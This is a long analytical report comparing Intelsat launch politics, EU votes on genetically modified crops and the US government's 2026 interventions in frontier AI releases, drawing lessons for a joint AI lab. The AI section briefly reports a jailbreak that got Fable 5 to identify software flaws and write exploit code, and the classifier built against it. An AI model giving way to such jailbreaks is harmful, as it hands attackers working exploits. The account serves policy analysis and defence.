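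Europa II then failed on a test flight in November 1971, and the Europeans cancelled it in April 1973. The Soviet Union told France and West Germany that it could not launch the Symphonie satellites before 1976. The United States could launch them sooner, and in June 1974 the two countries accepted terms much like those of 1968. They confirmed that the satellites were experimental and promised to follow Intelsat's decisions if they ever put them into regular service.

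The first satellite went up on 19 December 1974 and the second in August 1975, both on American rockets. *Symphonie 1 / 1974*, a page about the first satellite's engines, still lists it as experimental. If the satellites had been ready in mid-1973, as the CIA expected, an unconditional American offer might have saved about 18 months. The American conditions limited Symphonie's use more than they delayed its launch.

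### Consultation on "significant economic harm"

During the negotiations over the permanent treaty, the United States wanted Intelsat to remain the world's only international satellite system. Europe won the right to build regional systems, subject to Article XIV(d), which required a member planning a separate international system to consult Intelsat beforehand. The new system's satellites had to be technically compatible with Intelsat's and could not cause "significant economic harm" to the global network. Intelsat could only make recommendations and could not punish a member that ignored them.

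The treaty left the main terms vague. In December 1970 the CIA expected considerable debate over how much lost traffic would count as significant and how large a region could be. France wanted a region to include countries with shared history and language, which would have let a European system serve French-speaking Africa.

The article mattered to Europe mainly as a condition for getting an American rocket. In October 1970 the American diplomat U. Alexis Johnson wrote that the United States would launch a European satellite if Intelsat made no negative finding. The Europeans understood this to mean they could go ahead unless two thirds of the members voted against them. But in February 1971 Johnson wrote that a proposal needed two thirds in favour.

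Intelsat had 77 members, each with one vote on this question. If all of them voted, Europe needed 26 supporters under the first letter and 52 under the second. After pressure from Comsat and American aerospace companies, the United States had changed what would happen when members disagreed, and the wording of the article had little to do with this change.

By September 1971 the United States had also said that it would treat Intelsat's vote as binding when deciding whether to provide a launch. Europe could legally ignore Intelsat's recommendation, but without its own rocket it would now have to follow it. American officials had examined a European plan that offered telephone, data and television services within Europe, and television alone to some neighbouring countries. They judged the harm to Intelsat "measurable, but not significant", but would oppose the plan if it offered those neighbours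 anything more than television.

In June 1972 Johnson further objected that a European system could raise charges for Intelsat's customers and that one satellite would sit too close to the American coast. Most importantly, the proposed region reached into North Africa and the Middle East. President Richard Nixon announced a general launch policy that October, but Europeans and Americans disagreed about whether the policy made Intelsat's recommendations binding.

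Article XIV(d) did not keep competitors out for good. By the 1980s Intelsat was competing with several regional systems, including Europe's Eutelsat and the Arab countries' Arabsat.

### Whether the United States was protecting Intelsat

Historians generally agree that American launch policy encouraged Europe to build its own rocket, but they differ over how much the policy mattered and why the United States adopted it. The most obvious explanation for the policy is that it protected Intelsat. A presidential directive of September 1965 barred officials from helping other countries in ways that would significantly encourage separate communications satellite systems. The following year Arnold Frutkin, who ran NASA's international programmes, warned that an independent European system could seriously disrupt Intelsat.

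Other historians give more weight to nuclear weapons. A rocket that can launch a satellite can also carry a warhead, and the United States was trying to slow France's missile programme. This explains why the Americans guarded their rocket technology, but it doesn't explain well why they restricted launches, since NASA can launch a foreign satellite without the customer learning how the rocket works. Some American officials even wanted to help with Europe's civilian rockets, hoping the work would draw French engineers and money away from missiles.

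The pattern of American launches also suggests that the United States was protecting Intelsat. NASA launched European scientific satellites cheaply or for nothing, and reserved its strictest conditions for communications satellites. In one memorandum, American officials worried that launching a Canadian satellite outside Intelsat would leave "no way to deny" the Europeans the same help. Symphonie itself was a minor threat, since it could carry two television channels while Intelsat's new satellites could carry twelve. The Americans were more concerned about its successors and the precedent it would set.

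Intelsat's interests are harder to separate from those of American industry. In the early 1970s the United States had provided 52% of Intelsat's capital, but Intelsat spent 92% of its money there. Comsat and the aerospace companies lobbied for tighter launch conditions.

There was also a reasonable case for protecting the network. Intelsat had to cover its own costs, whereas governments could subsidise a regional rival. Losing traffic on busy routes could have raised prices for everyone else, which all the members had an interest in preventing. The reversal in early 1971 is better described as capture, because industry pressure changed the launch terms although the evidence on economic harm had not changed.

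### What the launch conditions cost the United States

The conditions strengthened the position of European politicians and engineers who wanted an independent rocket. Britain thought buying American launches was cheaper, and West Germany lost its enthusiasm after Europa II failed. Only France and Belgium supported a European rocket throughout. In late 1971 the European space organisation agreed to prefer European rockets that cost no more than 125% of the foreign price. The limit would not apply if the United States refused a launch.

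In July 1973 European governments agreed to build Ariane, a rocket based on a French design. West Germany got support for Spacelab, a laboratory to fly on the American Space Shuttle, and Britain got a maritime communications satellite. André Lebeau, a former president of the French space agency, later argued that Europe would never have approved Ariane if the United States had sold the two Symphonie launches without special conditions. He blamed clumsy American inflexibility, which he thought was based on a belief that Europe could not revive its rocket programme.

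Lebeau may overstate the case. France had wanted independence in space for years, and the July deal depended on hard bargaining among the Europeans. But the American conditions answered the strongest British objection, because a cheaper foreign rocket is a poor substitute if its owner can restrict what the satellite does. Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* describes a "catch" in the Symphonie launches that influenced European space decisions for years.

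The United States did benefit from protecting Intelsat, which kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade and gave American companies time to profit from it. Some American officials also expected the Space Shuttle to make any European rocket obsolete, so the risk of provoking Europe may have seemed small.

Ariane first flew in 1979 and had won most of the world's commercial launch business by the mid-1990s. American companies lost customers, and the US government lost its power to decide how European satellites could be used. If a member of a joint AI lab blocked a release to protect a company at home, it could lose influence in the same way, provided its partners were able to train a comparable model themselves. Those partners could release their model without accepting any of the lab's conditions, including those on safety.

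Intelsat became one of Ariane's regular customers. According to Arianespace (2020), the company that sells Ariane launches, Galaxy 17 was the 38th Intelsat satellite launched on Ariane since 1983, and Ariane had launched more than 60% of the satellites Intelsat then had in service.

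## European votes on genetically modified crops

At Intelsat, a major proposal failed if too few members supported it. In the EU, by contrast, a genetically modified (GM) crop can win approval even if most governments oppose it, because rejecting it takes as large a majority as approving it. GM crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered directly, for example so that maize makes its own insecticide. The EU's scientific advisers have often found such crops safe when most governments did not want them.

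### How the EU approves a GM crop

A company applies for permission to grow a crop in the EU, to import it as food or animal feed, or both. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the risks and publishes an opinion. If the opinion is favourable, the Commission normally drafts an approval and puts it to a committee of officials from all member governments.

The committee can approve or reject the draft only by a qualified majority. CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* (2017) gives the current threshold as 55% of governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Under the older system, each government had a fixed number of votes, with more for larger countries, and a qualified majority in 2014 was 260 of 352 votes.

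If neither side reaches the threshold, the result is "no opinion" and the governments vote again in an appeal committee. If that vote also gives no opinion, the Commission decides. Applications that predate the current procedure went to the Council's ministers instead, and if the ministers deadlocked for three months, the Commission had to approve the crop. The newer rules formally give the Commission more discretion. In a statement attached to the minutes published by the Council of the European Union (2014), the Commission said that it "may" adopt a measure when governments give no opinion. CAP Reform nevertheless describes the Commission as obliged to follow EFSA's advice on GM crops.

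Abstentions make a deadlock more likely. If F is the number of votes for a crop, A the number against and N the number abstaining, then under the older system

F + A + N = 352

and the governments approve the crop if F ≥ 260, reject it if A ≥ 260, and otherwise deadlock. An abstention therefore hurts both sides, because neither can count it towards 260. The Greens in the European Parliament blame repeated deadlocks partly on governments that abstain almost every time. But governments can also deadlock without any abstentions, since any number of supporting votes from 93 to 259 is too few to approve a crop and too many to let the others reject it.

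### The halt from 1998 to 2004

The EU stopped approving new GM crops in 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products. The five governments held 30 of the 87 votes then shared among the EU's 15 members, and 26 were enough to deny an approval the qualified majority it needed.

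The governments' votes alone should not have stopped approvals, because the Commission could still act after a deadlock. But the Commission promised that month to avoid going against the predominant view among governments on sensitive cases, according to Agence Europe's *Despite overwhelming political opposition of Council, TC 1507 will be cultivated* (2014). The halt depended on both the governments' opposition and the Commission's restraint.

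The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. *Agricultural Biotechnology* (Johnson and Hanrahan, 2005), a briefing for the US Congress, reported that the halt cost American maize growers about $300 million a year in exports to the EU. European officials replied that they had restored approvals as quickly as they could. The EU effectively ended the halt in May 2004 by approving a variety of GM maize.

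In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had maintained a general moratorium in practice between June 1999 and August 2003, and that this had caused "undue delay" in its approval procedures. It also found that several governments had banned products already approved by the EU without the risk assessments that WTO rules require.

The panel did not decide whether GM products are safe, whether they are equivalent to conventional ones or whether the EU may require approval before sale. It found that Argentina, which had also complained of discrimination, had not shown that the EU treated the products worse because they were foreign. The ruling therefore established that the delay was unjustified, but not that governments were protecting home producers. It also came two years after approvals had resumed, so an outside court of this kind would be a slow remedy for a joint lab whose models become outdated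 within months.

### The 2014 vote on maize 1507

The American seed company Pioneer applied in 2001 to grow maize 1507, which kills certain caterpillars that eat it. EFSA repeatedly judged the maize unlikely to harm people, animals or the environment. A committee of government officials deadlocked in February 2009. The Commission should then have sent the proposal to ministers but did not, so Pioneer sued, and in September 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had failed to act. The proposal reached the Council that November, and ministers discussed it on 11 February 2014, just before their three-month deadline.

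| Position | Governments | Weighted votes | Share of 352 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against approval | 19 | 210 | 59.7% |
| For approval | 5 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Abstaining | 4 | 65 | 18.5% |
| Needed to approve or reject | | 260 | 73.9% |

The Council of the European Union's press release, *3292nd Council meeting* (2014), reports only that there was no qualified majority for or against. Agence Europe names the governments on each side and gives the opponents 210 votes, which matches the sum of their treaty weights. The other totals in the table are calculated from the same weights.

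The governments announced their positions in a public debate but did not hold a formal vote (Reuters, *EU governments split over new GMO grain approval*, 2014). Greece's foreign minister, Evangelos Venizelos, who chaired the meeting, called the positions "voting intentions" (Pop, *GMO maize vote highlights "absurd" EU rules*, 2014). He was trying to leave the Commission free to withdraw its proposal.

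The opponents were 50 votes short of the threshold then in force, which was about 74%. CAP Reform says that they narrowly missed a threshold of 65%, but that figure belongs to the newer system. Germany abstained with 29 votes, as did Belgium, Portugal and the Czech Republic with 12 each. The opponents needed Germany and two of the other three to reject the maize. Chemistry World attributes Germany's position to sharp divisions among its states and political parties, so a domestic disagreement in one large member kept the EU from reaching a decision.

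Ignoring abstentions would not have broken the deadlock if the required share had stayed at 73.9%. Opponents had 210 of the 287 votes cast for or against, or 73.2%, which was just short. The high threshold was therefore as much of an obstacle as the abstentions.

The debate was public at the request of France, which hoped to pressure the governments that planned to abstain. European Parliament elections were due in May, and the French minister, Thierry Repentin, asked who would be able to explain during the campaign why the EU was approving a crop that most governments opposed. EU governments tend to delay unpopular decisions before national elections, but here the deadline and the court ruling left them little room to do so. Ministers could still tell voters that they had opposed the maize and let the Commission take the blame for approving it.

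### How the Commission handled the deadlock

The EU's health commissioner, Tonio Borg, said the Commission had to approve the maize. Agence Europe's *TC1507 genetically modified maize* (2014) reports that lawyers for the Council and the Commission disagreed about whether it did. The Commission did not approve the maize. After new research appeared on the possible environmental effects of such crops, the Commission asked EFSA to review its conclusions, and in 2016 EFSA found no reason to change them.

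When governments voted again in January 2017, 8 supported the maize, 13 opposed it and 7 abstained. The appeal committee also deadlocked in March (DW, *EU nations vote against GM crops*, 2017), and the decision returned to the Commission.

The Commission acted more readily on imports. Maize 1507 had been legal in the EU as food and animal feed since the mid-2000s. Governments deadlocked over renewing that permission in September 2017 and again in October, and the Commission granted the renewal in December. The European Commission (2018) later told Parliament that it saw no reason to withdraw it. The renewal did not cover cultivation, which the Commission still had not approved at the end of 2017, 16 years after Pioneer's application.

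An executive who is given the final say after a deadlock may still delay, because the decision may be as awkward for the executive as it was for the members. Pioneer's court victory forced the Commission to send the proposal to ministers but did not get the crop approved. The director of a joint lab with the same power could also delay a release by commissioning more tests, especially if the director depended on the members for money or reappointment.

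### Whether governments were protecting home producers

Some economists think European policy served European producers. In *Why are US and EU policies toward GMOs so different?*, Anderson and Jackson (2003) used a computer model of the world economy to estimate how GM crops, and restrictions on them, would affect different groups in the United States and the EU. They concluded that changes in producers' real incomes help explain why the two chose different policies. But the model only estimates who gains from a policy, and European farmers could have gained from restrictions that governments introduced for other reasons.

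Gregory Graff and David Zilberman suggested in 2004 that the chemical industry and influential farmers might be behind the policy. Insect-resistant crops need less insecticide, so they threaten the companies that make it. Graff, Hochman and colleagues (2015) add that companies already selling farm chemicals and seeds can benefit from public doubts about GM crops, which help keep out competitors. Relatively few inventions in the field came from Europe, so the technology had few advocates there.

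The more common explanation is that Europeans did not want GM food. *Why Does Biotech Regulation Differ So Much Between The US And EU?* describes public scepticism and food scares, including mad cow disease, as the usual justification for Europe's strict rules. According to Just Food, political scientist Diahanna Lynch and business school professor David Vogel also emphasise public resistance and effective campaign groups. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* presents the policy as part of a new European approach to risk in general.

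Graff and colleagues question whether public opinion was an independent cause. They cite research that found Europeans and Americans initially had similar attitudes to biotechnology, and suggest that government policy may have influenced what consumers later believed. The objection is serious because a government can point to public fear that its own restrictions helped to create. But similar attitudes at the start do not rule out a real change afterwards, and mad cow disease gave Europeans a reason to distrust official assurances about food.

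There was also some evidence of environmental risk. EFSA's scientists had warned of possible harm to butterflies and moths, and France complained that Pioneer had refused to strengthen its monitoring plans as EFSA advised. Borg asked how the maize could be dangerous to grow if it was safe to eat, but maize that is safe for people could still harm caterpillars living in and around the fields.

Governments' positions on maize 1507 offer a rough test of the protection theory. In 2014 it was opposed by France, Hungary, Italy and Romania, which all grow a lot of maize. Among countries that grow little, Latvia, Luxembourg and Malta also opposed it, while Finland and Estonia supported it. Spain, which grew most of the EU's GM maize, was in favour, possibly because of its farmers' interests.

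The difference between the EU's rules on growing and importing GM crops also counts against the theory. A government that wanted to shield maize growers from American competition would have tried hardest to stop imports. By the end of 2016 the EU had approved 55 GM crops for import, mostly for feed, so farmers in most of the EU had to compete with crops they were not allowed to plant. Protection is a more plausible motive from 1998 to 2004, when the halt reduced American maize exports.

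Pesticide companies could benefit from a ban on growing GM crops even if imports continued. But if they had controlled the policy, Germany would probably have opposed maize 1507, because Bayer and BASF, two of the world's largest makers of farm chemicals, are based there. Instead, Germany abstained when its vote could have helped defeat the maize. The companies' interests were also mixed. BASF developed a GM potato, won approval for it in 2010 and withdrew it in 2012.

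The evidence for protection is therefore weak after 2004 and somewhat stronger before then. Refusing a crop because citizens dislike it is political judgement rather than capture. A member of a joint lab could likewise defend refusing to release a model on the grounds that its citizens oppose it.

### Letting each country refuse cultivation

Directive (EU) 2015/412 tried to ease the deadlock by letting a government keep a GM crop out of its own fields without stopping other countries from growing it. While an application is pending, a government can ask that the company exclude its territory. If the company objects, the government can still impose a ban on grounds such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects, provided the ban does not conflict with EFSA's assessment of environmental risk. This allows countries to protect local farmers without presenting an economic objection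 as a scientific one.

Seventeen countries used the opt-out for their whole territory and two for part of it. The opt-out satisfied governments that wanted no GM crops at home, and some of them became less hostile to growing the crops elsewhere. Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Romania moved from opposing maize 1507 in 2014 to supporting it in 2017. Croatia, Malta and Slovakia moved from opposition to abstention, while Sweden moved in the opposite direction.

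Italy's switch to supporting the maize is informative because Italy had banned the crop at home. If it had opposed the maize in 2014 to protect its growers from more productive European rivals, the opt-out would have made that problem worse, since those rivals could now plant the crop and Italian farmers could not. Its support suggests that it cared more about whether the crop was grown in Italy. The directive was meant to let governments ban GM maize at home without voting against it in Brussels, though the Greens/EFA group accused Italy and Germany of inconsistency for doing so.

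The deadlock continued after the opt-out. Under the newer voting system, a qualified majority of the 28 members needed at least 16 governments. In January 2017, only 8 governments voted in favour and 13 against. Even with the opt-out, a government whose voters dislike GM crops may not want to be seen approving one for its neighbours.

National bans work for crops mainly because a field stays in one place, where an inspector can test the plants. Pollen can cross a border, but usually not far, and the directive requires countries that grow GM crops to take steps against contamination in border areas. The harvest is harder to contain. In 2015 the Commission proposed a similar opt-out for the use of GM food and feed, and the European Parliament rejected it, partly because it could have brought back border checks within the EU's single market.

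Software crosses borders more easily than grain. A country could forbid companies on its territory from offering a new AI model, but residents might reach it through a foreign service, and anyone could copy the weights if the lab published them. The country's firms would still face foreign competitors that used the model. If the model helped someone release a dangerous virus, the ban would not protect the country's people from infection.

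### The 2026 law on gene-edited plants

In 2026 the EU adopted a law that exempts many plants made with new genomic techniques from this approval process. These techniques include gene editing and can make precise changes to a plant's DNA without adding genes from an unrelated species. Governments approved the law in the Council in the spring, according to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Council Adopts Regulation on New Genomic Techniques* (2026), and Parliament accepted the Council's text without amendments on 17 June.

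The law divides the plants into two categories. The first covers plants whose genetic changes could also have occurred naturally or through conventional breeding. Lithuania's Ministry of Environment (2026), in *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques*, says that these will be treated much like conventional crops. The second covers the rest, and ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* notes that a government may restrict or ban their cultivation in its own country. The law applies two years after it enters into force, so its effects will not appear before the second half of 2028.

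Governments have largely given up their vote on each new plant in the first category. The most important decision becomes which category a plant belongs to, and companies will have a strong incentive to design plants that qualify for the first.

The governments that had repeatedly failed to reach a qualified majority on a single variety of maize reached one on this general rule. They may have found it easier to agree on categories because no minister had to defend a particular company's plant to voters.

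## The United States government and AI release dates in 2026

In 2026, the United States government intervened in individual AI releases while its general rules were still unfinished or unpublished. The EU, by contrast, was adopting a general rule for gene-edited plants that year. The US interventions changed when people could use a frontier model, though the government was dealing with private companies rather than fellow members of a joint lab.

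| Date in 2026 | Step | Power used | Who had to wait | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | The Pentagon labels Anthropic a "supply chain risk" | Official designation | Nobody | No release delayed |
| 2 June | The president orders a scheme for early government access | Executive order, voluntary for companies | Trusted partners, then the public | Up to 30 days per model |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control law | In practice, all users | 19 days for Fable 5 |
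| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies | White House request | Everyone else | A few weeks planned |
| July | Officials reportedly choose who gets sensitive models | Voluntary, according to the White House | Organisations without approval | No stated limit |
| September | The White House reportedly asks companies to keep new models from British testers | Request | Britain's testing institute | Until American tests finish |

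### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, refused to let the US military use them for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Frenkel and Swanson's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* reported that in March the Pentagon labelled the company an unacceptable supply chain risk, which could limit federal agencies' use of its models. Anthropic sued. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026) reported that many observers saw the label as retribution.

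The label did not delay a release. The dispute was about how the military could use models that were already deployed, and the government wanted to deploy them more widely than the developer would allow. Of the episodes in 2026, this one comes closest to a government pushing deployment forward for a military advantage. It also makes the government's later actions against Anthropic harder to interpret, because each could have been part of the same dispute.

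Anthropic itself was the first to hold a model back. On 7 April it announced Mythos, which is exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software, and offered it only to selected companies, including Apple, Google and several security firms, through a programme called Project Glasswing. GZERO Media reports that three days later the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called finance leaders together to discuss the threat to banks. On 17 April administration officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and afterwards sounded much friendlier, possibly because the government wanted access to Mythos, which its main civilian cybersecurity agency still lacked.

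### The executive order on early access

On 20 March, the White House published a plan that would leave AI companies largely free of regulation. Two months later, it was preparing an order on government access to new models. It invited AI executives to the signing, then abruptly postponed it (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster links the postponement to fears that the order would make the United States less competitive in AI (*Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, 2026).

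President Donald Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. One of the few changes was a shorter waiting period. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners received it. Some people in the industry had pushed for 14 days, but the signed order allows up to 30.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to design the scheme. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then give the government early access and work with it to choose "trusted partners", who also get the model early. The 30-day period ends when those partners receive the model, so the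 public could wait much longer.

The order describes the scheme as voluntary and says that it does not authorise any compulsory licence for releasing AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department required a licence for two models under a different law.

### The licence requirement for Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. American and British officials had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the release (The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

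At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

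The letter would have allowed Americans to keep using the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Lutnick had warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or similar countries might use the models, but he had not described the evidence for this.

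The evidence seems to have come from Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones, and that it stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. However, the classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

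On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence for Mythos 5, and some American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure regained access. For a few days they could use Mythos 5 while the public still could not use Fable 5, which had more safeguards. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". Fable's users had waited nearly three weeks, longer than the title suggests.

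Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work with its testers and computing power for its research. Frenkel and Swanson report that Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The government dropped the licence requirement but kept a threat that could influence the date of the next release.

### The legal basis for the licence

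Export controls usually apply to goods, software and technical information that leave the country or reach foreigners inside it. The Commerce Department often tells chip makers by private letter that they need a licence for particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign person in the world.

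Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. The second, under a separate regulation, lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

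Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) explains why it was doubtful that either power covered the models. People use Claude over the internet and never receive a copy of it, and in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court to have the order cancelled.

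Despite those legal doubts, Anthropic shut the models down on the evening of the order. The controls lasted only 18 days, so a court would have had to act very quickly to change the date.

### OpenAI's limited launch

The government was more cautious with OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, and intervened before the launch. The White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved customers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before releasing it. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

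The government only made a request, and neither side has named a legal power behind it. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in public, saying in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* only that it had told the government about the partners' participation.

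The limited launch took place on 26 June, with about 20 companies. OpenAI had shown the government the model's abilities over the previous month and thought it might have to release the model in stages. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not expected limits this severe. Altman hoped to release the model generally a couple of weeks later. OpenAI objected that this kind of process kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems, and should not become permanent. It cooperated because it thought doing so was the fastest way to a broad release.

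OpenAI's own tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. It found weaknesses in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a full working attack on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that a skilled attacker could combine the model with other tools, which supports some caution. It is less clear why the safe number of customers was about 20 rather than 200.

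### Who chooses the customers

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that officials were now deciding which organisations could use the most sensitive models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The report, relayed by Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, said that the government was acting through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was voluntary. Anthropic had previously chosen the Glasswing partners itself, and OpenAI had done the same for a similar programme called Daybreak.

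Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company may be legally free to refuse and still have good reason to agree, particularly after seeing what happened to Anthropic in June. The World Bank research found favouritism in payments that the board never voted on, and the choice of customers is similarly easy to overlook. Two companies in the same industry could receive a model weeks apart without any official change to its release date.

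The general scheme was supposed to make such decisions more predictable. The White House finished it in August, but CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the scheme was still unpublished. Outsiders could not compare individual decisions with the criteria officials were meant to apply, and the tests that define a covered model were classified anyway. The good reasons for keeping details of cyberattacks secret apply less strongly to rules on how long officials may take or whether a rejected customer can appeal.

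### Whether the government singled out Anthropic

The US government was not making decisions for a joint body, so strictly speaking it could not capture one. The capture test is still useful here, but for the June order it is most informative to change the company, rather than the election date or the location of an industry.

Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 identified. Every model it tested could reproduce the code that exploited one of those flaws. If that code was the reason for the order, the government should have been just as worried about GPT-5.5, but it restricted only Anthropic's models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Just Security notes that the earlier supply chain label led some people to suspect the government was targeting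 the company.

Anthropic was testing its own product and wanted it back on sale, which is a reason for some caution about its results. The tests may also not have addressed the government's main concern. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. A narrow jailbreak of Fable 5 could be a sign that someone would soon find a broader one. GPT-5.5 did not have the same capability behind its safeguards, so the government could reasonably treat it differently from Fable 5 even though the demonstrated harm was the same.

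The feud was also fading by June. CNA's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models, Axios reports* mentions signs that relations were improving across parts of the government. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about this level of capability regardless of who developed it. The government also lifted the controls after Anthropic built a fix, and officials would have had less reason to do so if they mainly wanted to punish the company.

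The government probably intervened in both cases because of security concerns. The feud may help explain why Anthropic received an order with a threat of penalties while OpenAI received a request. But Fable 5 was already on the market and GPT-5.6 was not, which could also explain the difference. The government's response to a similar jailbreak of an OpenAI model after its launch would be a clearer test.

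### Competition with China

Fear of China gave the government reasons both to delay releases and to speed them up. A widely available model could help Chinese intelligence services find flaws in American systems, the danger Lutnick named in his letter. But long delays could reduce the American lead in AI, and the June order describes that lead as a goal alongside security.

In trying to balance these aims, officials cut the wait from 90 days in the May draft to 30 days in the final order. In April, GZERO Media cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese language models were about seven months behind American ones. If each day of waiting shortened the American lead by a day, 90 days would have used up about 42% of it and 30 days about 14%. The actual loss is probably smaller, because a company can keep using an unreleased model and developing the next one. Still, the estimate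 may help explain why companies and officials argued so hard over a two-month difference.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told GZERO that American willingness to hold models back depended on China being several months from having its own version. If he is right, a smaller lead would shorten the tests even if the models were just as dangerous. In a joint lab, members that care less than the United States about winning the race would share the added risk of a shorter test.

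The Chinese threat does not fully explain the June order. Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was among those that reproduced the results of Amazon's technique in Anthropic's tests. Withholding Fable 5 would therefore not have denied Chinese intelligence that ability, although it could have denied them any others that a better jailbreak might reveal.

Nationality was also a crude measure of risk. The order treated a Canadian engineer at Anthropic like a Russian intelligence officer, and would have let an American criminal keep access. The partial exemption two weeks later benefited American organisations first, which protected American infrastructure but also gave them an advantage over equally trustworthy organisations abroad. The published evidence does not show which of these effects the government cared about more.

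### The November elections

Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026. If the pre-election window is the last six months before the vote, the executive order, the licence requirement, the GPT-5.6 request and the reported request about British testers all fell inside it. This overlap means little by itself, because congressional elections take place every two years, so a quarter of all dates fall in such a window, and the most powerful models happened to appear in the same months. There is also no comparable set of American interventions outside the window.

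AI mattered to voters in the midterms. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), which the law firm WilmerHale published two weeks after the vote, describes it as a newly prominent issue. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress. In April, McGuire had predicted that opposing all regulation would soon become politically untenable.

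An electoral motive is therefore plausible, but neither WilmerHale's analysis nor the accounts of the June and September decisions link a release date to the election. The Fable episode fits such a motive poorly, because the government lifted the controls 18 weeks before the vote and never published the original letter. A government that wanted credit for protecting voters from dangerous AI would probably have announced its order and kept it in force longer. Voters' main complaints also differed from the government's stated concern, which was cyberattacks.

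The unpublished August scheme fits an electoral motive somewhat better. EU governments tend to postpone unpopular decisions until after a vote, and an administration facing both anxious voters and an industry opposed to regulation might also prefer to keep its rules vague. But secrecy about cyber tests and ordinary disagreement inside the government would produce the same delay. Axios reports that officials had already argued for weeks over how strict and compulsory the June order should be.

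The new Congress may produce better evidence. WilmerHale expects Democrats to use hearings and subpoenas to examine how government agencies have handled AI, including export controls and cybersecurity. Internal messages about the timing of a release could show whether anyone discussed the election. The president's party will also no longer control Congress, the condition under which Kersting and Kilby found the clearest signs of informal American influence at the World Bank. However, the informal requests of 2026 came while the president's party still controlled both chambers, so such requests do not require divided government.

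### What carries over to a joint lab

The companies had no vote on the government's decisions. They could obey, negotiate or sue, and both mainly negotiated. Members of a joint lab would have more ways to resist, because they could vote against the United States, withhold money or leave. One government may therefore find it harder to delay a shared release than the 2026 cases suggest.

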